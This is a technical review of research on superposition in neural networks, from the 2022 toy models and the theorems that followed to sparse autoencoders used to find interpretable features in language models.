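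With n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons, the simple solution covers only 20 features. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. At p = 1 and p = 0.3, each neuron processed a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons had become slightly polysemantic, and at p = 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons processed the less important features. At p = 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network was computing a useful approximation of a non-linear function for more features than the simple solution covers. This is computation in superposition, a stronger finding than storage in superposition, because the network could work on the features without first unpacking them into separate neurons.

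Elhage and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in one network. In their illustration, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its activation to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference therefore runs from A to B. Whenever A would disturb B's output, a second neuron inhibits that output strongly enough to make its total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. They called this asymmetric superposition.

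The experiment doesn't measure how much computation superposition adds. Changing p changes the task, so the losses at different levels of sparsity are not comparable. Absolute value is also an easy case, since each output depends on only one input. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question what other computations a network could perform in superposition.

Many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Their strongest activations would almost all come from the main feature, and their weak activations from a mixture. The same group had earlier seen this activation pattern in its language models with SoLU. This suggests that neurons in those models may combine features in a similar way, but other arrangements could produce the same pattern.

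### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Superposition gives an attacker one way to do this, because it makes the output for a feature depend slightly on many other features instead of on that feature alone. The attacker can push each of those other features a little in whichever direction does the most harm.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing inputs by at most a tenth of their average size. They calculated the most damaging change from the weights, because the usual step-by-step search failed when the ReLUs were almost always at zero. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The definition of a feature's dimensionality, D_i, suggests why. If feature directions have length 1 and we ignore the ReLU and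 bias, the worst input change of a given size shifts the output for feature i by an amount proportional to 1/√D_i. The squared error therefore grows as 1/D_i, which is the number of features sharing the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80 percent as large as an input. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that do not involve it. The unwanted connections between features, called interference weights, also make networks harder to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to toy models to study these weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, because they had come to see them as a central obstacle to explaining a network's behaviour in general and not just on one example.

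### Replications and the step to real networks

Researchers at several other organisations reproduced the core results, some working from an early draft, and Elhage and colleagues published these researchers' comments with the paper. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research repeated the basic experiments, the phase diagrams and the main plot for features of equal importance, and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. McGrath reproduced the basic experiments and the phase diagrams, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced plots of the basic results, the dimensionalities and the jumps during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute replicated some key graphs in very small models. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, later repeated the basic results and all the experiments on networks that copy their input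 through a middle layer with a ReLU.

The replications make a coding error an unlikely explanation for the results and leave little doubt that small networks trained on such data use superposition. They don't show whether real networks resemble the toy ones, because every replication used artificial data made of sparse features, an assumption that critics later questioned. Sachan's finding means that the exact boundaries in the phase diagram may apply only to networks with a ReLU.

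Elhage and colleagues thought the best available check on the toy model was its agreement with what researchers had seen in real networks, and they gave four examples. Polysemantic neurons exist, and they often occur in the same layer as monosemantic ones. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers, which would make sense if the properties detected there, such as floppy ears, are rarer than the edges detected early on. The first MLP layer of a language model is often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because it has to distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

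This support is modest because researchers knew of all four patterns before the toy model existed, and nobody had measured how rare the relevant features were in either network. The explanations for InceptionV1 and the first MLP layer are reasonable guesses about sparsity that a measurement could have contradicted. One would also expect many polysemantic neurons in a network with no more features than neurons, if the features lay at an angle to the neuron axes.

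Elhage and colleagues thought superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably generalise beyond the toy model, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples would too. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training. That ranking fits their experiments, since the argument for sharing dimensions requires only rare features and a readout that can suppress small errors, whereas the pentagons and tetrahedra deform or break when just one feature out of five becomes rarer than the rest.

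The researchers could confirm superposition in the toy networks because they knew the features, but they had no statistical test that could detect it in a network whose features were unknown. For real networks, they suggested either training models without superposition or using dictionary learning to find the feature directions after training. They hoped eventually to list every feature for the sake of safety. A penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from the toy networks but raised the loss, and they expected the increase to be large in a competitive language model.

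## Later toy models and theorems, October 2022 to 2026: one idea becomes several

In the 2022 toy networks, three effects usually appeared together: features outnumbered dimensions, their directions overlapped, and a ReLU recovered their values with little error. When the hidden layer had its own ReLU, its neurons also became polysemantic. Later models and proofs showed that some of these effects can occur without the others. In most of this work, a feature is still one coordinate of an artificial input, but in the exceptions the word refers to something else.

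### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. They measured each feature's share by its capacity, which Shi and colleagues show is the same quantity as the dimensionality D_i from the 2022 toy model. Capacity runs from 0 for a feature with no direction to 1 for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

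The new part was a rule for dividing the network's limited capacity among features. If moving a little capacity from one feature to another lowers the loss, the original division was not the best one. At the optimum, a little more capacity must therefore lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has part of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still lower the loss by at least λ per unit when the feature has nearly all of one. It gets none if even the first bit would lower the loss by less than λ. This explains why so many features in the toy networks had either a full dimension or none. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each extra bit of capacity lowers the loss more than the last, the best division gives every feature either a full dimension or none.

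Scherlis and colleagues worked out when returns diminish in a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of its m neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. The first sum measures errors in each feature's own contribution and the second measures interference, so interference matters less relative to those errors when kurtosis is high. When κ is at most 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the m most important features take one dimension each. When κ is above 3, features whose importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions.

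A feature that is active with probability p, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p. Sharing becomes worthwhile in this model when kurtosis exceeds 3, which for such a feature means p below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and features can share even if one is almost 90 times as important as another. A feature that is always active and occasionally takes very large values can also have a kurtosis above 3, so sparsity is only one way to make sharing worthwhile in this model.

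The quadratic network's shared features formed one large, less orderly block instead of triangles or pentagons. This supports the earlier suspicion that the neat shapes depended on details of the toy model. Capacity describes only how directions are arranged, so a feature with half a dimension may be easy or hard to recover.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyzed how much sharing dimensions between features can lower the loss. They studied a close variant of the 2022 network, replacing the ReLU with an odd power r, such as the cube, to make the analysis easier, and compared its loss with that of a network that always outputs zero. Orthogonal directions reduce the loss by an amount of order p × m, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions, and no linear network can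 do better. With the power r and overlapping directions, the reduction can reach order p × m^r, which for ten dimensions and a cube is a hundred times larger, ignoring constants. The proof establishes the order of the best possible reduction only when features are extremely rare, with p below about 1/m^r. For more common features, its upper and lower bounds diverge.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

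If features share neurons because a network has too few, adding neurons should end the sharing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, gave their networks 1,024 neurons for 512 features. The networks had to recover the 512 feature values from a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. The researchers then activated the features one by one and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response.

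Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not determine what algorithm these neurons carried out. Starting the biases at about −1 steered training towards highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. When the task was to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

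The number of polysemantic neurons in these networks thus depended on the path training took. Some scarcity remained, because the networks still received 512 features through 64 dimensions and their neurons had to distinguish real features from interference. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mainly adjusted the confidence of the output.

According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) removed this remaining shortage by studying models with at least as many dimensions as features, and still found polysemantic neurons, which they called incidental. Random starting weights can lead training to assign several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. Such collisions are common even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features were each assigned at random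 to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer has run out of dimensions, and counting such neurons can't show how many features the layer represents.

### When there is little data

The 2022 networks trained on an endless supply of fresh examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. Each example had 10,000 features, about ten of them active, and the network had two dimensions. They rescaled every example to the same length, which made memorising easier, and chose conditions to produce an extreme version of the effect.

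With a small training set, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activation vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network represented the examples in superposition, much as earlier networks had represented features. With many thousands of examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues called the two kinds of solution "data point features" and "generalizing features", and suggested that memorisation might consist of using the first kind.

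Between these two regimes, the error on new examples rose before it fell, so more data at first made the network worse. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called double descent, in much larger networks. Here it coincided with the change from storing examples to storing features. It also appeared in networks with more than two dimensions, where a larger network sometimes did worse than a smaller one.

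Adam Jermyn replicated the three regimes, but his networks began to represent features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. When he varied how rare the features were, the networks began to represent them when each had appeared about ten times in the training set, although the pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU.

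Someone who looked only for tidy geometry in the networks trained on small datasets would conclude that the training examples were the features. Yet only the number of examples had changed, not the properties that generated the data. A direction in a network may therefore represent something the network has memorised rather than a property that recurs across inputs. Nobody had yet shown whether large networks memorise in the same way.

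### How many dimensions a readout needs

Overlapping directions are useful only if the features can be recovered, and how well this works depends on the readout. With the antipodal pair, a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer, while every linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance. A researcher who looked for one of these features with a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to activations) would get the same mediocre score at every p and might wrongly conclude that the feature was only weakly represented.

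Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turned this distinction into a general theory. They define a feature as any rule that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a network represents it. They distinguish linear representation, in Elhage and colleagues' sense, from linear accessibility, which requires each feature to have a probe vector v_i whose dot product with the activations gives the feature's value to within a tolerance ε. Researchers have often treated these properties as equivalent. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions each property requires if any k of n features may be active together.

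The answer for linear access comes from using each feature's own direction as its probe. If k features are active and no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total interference is at most ε. Among n random directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log n / m). Keeping that overlap below ε/k takes about k² log n / ε² dimensions.

Choosing probes that differ from the feature directions hardly helps. The table of dot products v_i · W_j would need values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 everywhere else. But its rank is at most m, the number of dimensions, and Garg and colleagues prove that a low-rank table can't come close enough to these values. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2k feature directions. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so the errors add up when an input activates those k features. The number of dimensions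 must therefore grow almost as fast as k².

Compressed sensing reads out features by sparse optimisation, which searches for the simplest set of feature values that fits the activations. This needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. The table compares the formulas for a million features, with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1.

| Readout | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
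| Sparse optimisation, enough | k log(n/k) | 115 | 216 |
| One linear map, at least | (k² / log k) log(n/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| One linear map, enough | k² log n | 1,382 | 5,526 |

In the table, doubling k slightly less than doubles the width for sparse optimisation but quadruples the width that suffices for a linear map. The numbers themselves are not estimates for any real network, because the theorems omit constants that may be large. For a tolerance of 0.1, the factor 1/ε² alone multiplies the last row by 100.

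Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold. This is compatible with the success of the ReLU with the antipodal pair because the two results use different standards. The ReLU readout has a small average error because the two features rarely occur together. When both are active with the same value, they cancel and the readout outputs zero for both, as if they were absent. The theorem requires the readout to work for every combination of k features, including those that cancel in this way.

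How much the k² bound matters thus depends on whether rare failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixed a set of active features, drew the directions at random, and asked how often a linear readout fails. The individual errors then have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, a width of

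(2k/ε²) log(2n/δ)

keeps the chance of failure below δ. This formula includes its constants. For a million features, ten of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, it gives about 1,530 dimensions. The same kind of estimate gives about 26,000 if no two directions may overlap by more than ε/k, as the guarantee for every input demands. The saving relies on random directions that are independent of which features are active. Training can violate this assumption, and in the 2022 toy networks, which features occurred together did influence how their directions lined up.

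### Storing features and computing with them

All these widths concern recovering values that a layer already holds, but a network also has to compute new features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) called the first representational superposition and the second computational superposition, and noted that researchers understood computational superposition less well. The absolute-value network of 2022 had shown that a trained network could compute in superposition, but not how much it could compute this way.

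Two theoretical papers from 2024, which Shi and colleagues review, gave different kinds of answer. Hänni and colleagues studied a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair among n on/off features. They connected each neuron to a random subset of the features and gave it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two of its inputs are on. The AND of a pair is read by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but the average remains accurate if few features are on at once.

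When each of the n input features has its own axis, the number of neurons needs to grow only like (log n)⁸. This growth rate describes very large n. For a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, which is fewer than the 500 billion pairwise ANDs the layer would compute but far more than the number of features. If the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with √n.

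Adler and Shavit instead derived a limit on what a network can compute. In the tasks they considered, the network must output a specified list of ANDs in a specified order. A million outputs can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders, so the network's weights must contain about 18.5 million bits to specify one of them. If each weight held one bit, a single layer of m × m weights would need m to be about 4,300. By contrast, storing a million features, with a fixed number active, takes a number of dimensions proportional to the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 14. In general, a layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, but a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only about m²/log m outputs of this kind. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

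This limit applies to a network design that must handle every task in the family, and a particular function may need much less. The layer of Hänni and colleagues computes about n²/2 ANDs with a width of roughly √n without violating the limit, because "all pairs" is one fixed task and the weights need not specify which version to carry out.

Neither paper shows that training finds such solutions. Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND readable. So a probe that detects "French and about music" in a layer's activations may have found a combination that the network neither learned nor uses.

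### The dispute over compressed computation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) offered what looked like a trained example of computation in superposition. Its network had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with 50 neurons. The naive solution computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored input adds 1/6 to the loss on average when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss. The paper called this "compressed computation" and already suggested that it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

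Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's design. The network embedded its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and passed them to the output through a connection that bypassed the neurons. They showed that this is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

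y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each output. The neurons could lower the loss by fitting part of this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, sparse inputs no longer gave the network any advantage over the naive solution. A network that had already learned with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. Up to a point, the advantage also grew with the size of M.

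This is strong evidence against the original example, since computing 100 ReLUs with shared neurons should work at least as well without the mixture. The mechanism is still partly unexplained, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single training runs.

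In a later paper with the same senior author, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) argue that a modified network likely does compute in superposition. They removed the bypass, which also removed the mixture. Trained on squared error, the network still ignored half the inputs. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Every power above 2 that they tried had this effect. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same total squared error, but with fourth powers the single error gives 1 and the four smaller ones total ¼. Spreading errors over many inputs therefore gives a much lower loss than ignoring a few.

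Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network did it. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. The output weights decode these combinations almost exactly as the inverse of the input weights would. When they moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another with an equally large combination, the strongest output switched to the second input in every case. Given the list of combinations, they needed only three numbers to rebuild a network whose loss was 13 percent higher than the trained network's, whereas the naive solution's loss was 28 times as high. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 percent of their correct size, which reduces the false signals that active inputs add to inactive outputs.

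The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles suggest a disagreement. The original network probably did not compute in superposition, and a network with a clean target and a different loss probably does. The combinations of neurons resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, although the trained network computes continuous values and has only one layer. It remains odd that squared error produced shared computation in the 2022 absolute-value network but not here. Part of the reason may be that only the earlier network had a final ReLU, which could erase negative interference.

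*The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer having fewer neurons than functions, so this alone doesn't establish computation in superposition. It asks researchers who claim computation in superposition to state their criterion. Average error can mislead, since a layer that computes an enormous number of functions can have an average error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still get at least one function wrong on most inputs.

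### Width and the loss of language models

Superposition may also be relevant to neural scaling laws, which describe the regular way a model's loss falls as the model grows. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in toy networks with strong superposition, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. Interference, measured as the squared overlap between two feature directions, also averages 1/m when many directions spread evenly through m dimensions. If feature frequencies drop steeply enough from the most common to the rarest, the loss follows a different power of m.

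Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with openly available language models and found that the loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. That is close to the predicted power of 1, but other mechanisms could produce a similar number. For direct evidence of superposition, they examined the output head, the final matrix that turns a model's activations into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). They treated the tokens as the features and measured the lengths and overlaps of the corresponding rows. Tokens are convenient because, like the features in a toy model, they form a list known in advance. No such list exists for the layers before the output head, where researchers had found the polysemantic neurons of language models, and Liu and colleagues' measurements do not cover those layers.

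## Dictionary learning on language models, December 2022 to March 2025

Researchers at Anthropic tried both remedies they had proposed in 2022: training networks without superposition, and applying dictionary learning to networks that were already trained. They gave up on the first after producing models whose neurons typically activated one at a time. These models had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

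*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained this with a small example. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each feature calls for a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise divides its probability equally among the other three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either of the first two features, the network always divides its probability equally between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The argument depends on the loss that language models use, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, and need not hold for squared error.

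In the toy models, a feature was a coordinate of the input that the experimenters had chosen, but nobody has a list of such features for a language model. Over the next two years, researchers increasingly used "feature" to mean a unit of a learned dictionary that had passed certain tests, so the word's meaning came to depend on what those tests could establish.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units, called latents. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

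f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation vector x with m entries into a list of latents f, which is usually much longer. The second line, the decoder, adds up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. These directions are the columns of W_d. They all have length 1, and together they form the dictionary. The biases b_e and b_d are learned along with the weights. Training minimises

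L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i,

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its strength. If the directions could have any length, the SAE could escape the penalty by making them longer and the latents smaller.

For example, a layer with two neurons might have an SAE with three latents whose directions form a triangle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, each encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero and λ = 0.2. For the activation vector (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the biases gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, which the ReLU turns into 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder outputs (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

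When the same vector can be rebuilt in several ways, the L1 penalty favors the one whose latents have the smallest sum. The sum 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ also equals (2, 0), but its latents add up to 5 instead of 2, so its penalty is 1.0 instead of 0.4. The penalty also makes active latents systematically too small. Rebuilding the vector exactly, with the first latent at 2, gives a loss of 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.39 above.

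A second vector shows a limit of the encoder. If the first feature is present with strength 2 and the second with strength 1, the activation vector is (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the first latent is active, at 1.4, and the encoder misses the second feature. Its loss is 1.04, whereas setting the latents to 2 and 1 would have given 0.6. A full sparse optimisation would have found a solution at least that good, but the encoder can't because it only takes one dot product per latent and applies a ReLU.

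Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over stronger methods partly because SAEs scale to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at reading features out of superposition. The choice of readout therefore helps define what counts as a feature, because a property that only a full optimisation could recover would not appear among the SAE's latents.

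### Recovering features that are known in advance

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether a network as simple as an SAE finds the right directions. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made artificial activation vectors by adding up about five of them at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Because they knew the true directions, they could grade the result by finding the most similar learned direction for each one and averaging the cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean the SAE had found every feature.

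The SAE recovered nearly all the directions across almost a tenfold range of λ. It also did so with up to eight times as many latents as features. When λ was too low, however, it reconstructed the activations accurately from the wrong directions. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features. This is a problem because reconstruction is easy to measure on a real network, but recovery is not.

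Without a list of the true features to check against, Sharkey and colleagues looked for other ways to judge a dictionary. One sign was dead latents, which never activate. On the artificial data, these appeared when the dictionary had more latents than there were features or when λ was too high. Another sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries were unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so agreement suggested that both were right. On a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, even a dictionary of about 100,000 latents had no dead ones, and the average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The researchers could not tell whether the dictionaries were too small, the data too noisy or the training too short.

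Others soon repeated the experiment on artificial data. One replication, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, described the original method as struggling on real models, although a later update had shown promise on extremely small ones.

The success on artificial data also relied on the data having the structure that an SAE looks for, since every vector was a sum of a few fixed directions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) says that SAEs should recover a model's true features as long as few are active at once and each corresponds to a direction. Researchers could not check beforehand whether a language model met this condition, and they had no known features to compare the results with afterwards. They instead tested whether people could understand the latents and whether changing them changed the output in a sensible way.

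### Scoring latents by their descriptions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mostly studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Unlike Bricken and colleagues, they used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, so each latent had only one direction. Training took less than an hour on a single GPU.

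Their wording still distinguished "network features", the unknown directions the model uses, from "dictionary features", the directions the SAE had learned. They hoped every network feature would have a close match in the dictionary, but had no way to measure this.

To score thousands of latents, they used a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. It works as follows:

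1. Record a latent's activation on every token in 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments that activate the latent most, and ask what the latent responds to.
3. Give that description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten new fragments, five that activate the latent strongly and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

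The correlation is the latent's automated interpretability score. A score of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents per layer with the same number of directions from other sources, including the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions whose values are far from normally distributed. Latents scored much higher than the other directions in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer the improvement was minimal. Scores fell considerably when the researchers used only random fragments, but the latents still scored higher than the other directions.

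The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description of the highest-scoring latent combined the number 5 with a weaker response to personal names and some nouns. A latent can score high without being monosemantic, because its description may list several unrelated things and still predict its activations. A latent in a late layer may score low because it is easiest to explain by its effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

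### Editing latents to test what they do

A description of when a latent is active doesn't show that the model uses it. SAEs offer a fairly clean way to check, because they are trained only on the model's activations, not its output. If changing a latent alters the output as its description suggests, that is independent evidence that the model uses the latent.

One such test is ablation, removing a latent's contribution while the model runs. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active on certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the latent helps the model complete words such as "let's". Two other latents responded to apostrophes in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't".

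Another test, patching, copies latent values from one run of the model to another. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Bob". They ran the model on a version with a different name, such as Vanessa, and saved its latents. They then ran it on the original sentence and replaced each activation vector x with

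x' = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄_j − c_j) d_j,

where c_j and c̄_j are the values of latent j in the original and altered sentences, and F is the set of latents to be changed. In one layer of Pythia-410M, it took fewer latents than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that it came from sparsity and not merely from having many directions.

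The dictionaries also failed to capture much of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a severe loss of ability. They also looked for a value of λ at which the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy changes sharply, which might have indicated the true number of active features. The trade-off was smooth everywhere, which they took as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

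### A close look at one layer

Bricken and colleagues chose a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP. With only one layer, each latent has a nearly linear effect on the scores of the possible next tokens. This made it easy to calculate which tokens a latent promotes, but also made the model an unusually favourable case for a theory of linear features. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096. Of its latents, 168 were dead and another 292 were active too rarely to be included in the analysis.

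"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few latents in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active. Arabic's share rises to 98 percent when the latent's value is above 5 and falls to 25 percent when the latent is barely active. The latent also misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires. No single neuron is equivalent to the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the latent's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons.

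They then tested the latent's effects. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. They also steered the model by holding the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model produced text that matched the latent's description. Ablation shows what the latent contributes on ordinary text, while steering shows what its direction can do in a context where the latent would normally be inactive.

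These examples were hand-picked, so the researchers also had to show that a typical latent was interpretable. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each score, out of a maximum of 14, combined his confidence in his interpretation, how well it fitted the activations and the promoted tokens, and how specific it was. He rated samples from the whole range of activations separately, because the group's SoLU study had relied too heavily on the strongest ones. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues thought this might mean that some latents lay at a slight angle to the direction they were meant to find.

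Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude described latents and neurons from examples, then predicted their activations on new text, and its predictions were much better for latents. It also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would promote, choosing between promoted and random tokens. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent. The second test is harder because it checks descriptions based on inputs against outputs. Claude's errors on latents also show that the descriptions were incomplete.

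Bricken and colleagues tested whether the latents belonged to the model or merely reflected its training text. They shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens. The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts and were hard to make sense of. The researchers also trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start. The typical latent in the first model had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the Arabic latent, the correlation was 0.91. This agreement makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of a single training run. It is weaker evidence that they are the features the model uses, because both models learned from the same data and both SAEs had the same design.

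Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. Only 4 percent of the directions were well explained by a single neuron and another 4 percent by two to ten. The remaining 92 percent were spread across more neurons. Over half of the latents were almost never active, and most of these shared nearly the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

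Bricken and colleagues estimated how much of the layer the dictionary covered by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss 21 percent as much as deleting the activations did, so by their measure the SAE recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent. They advised caution with these figures because each further gain may require many more latents, and some of the latents that contribute to the recovery are not interpretable.

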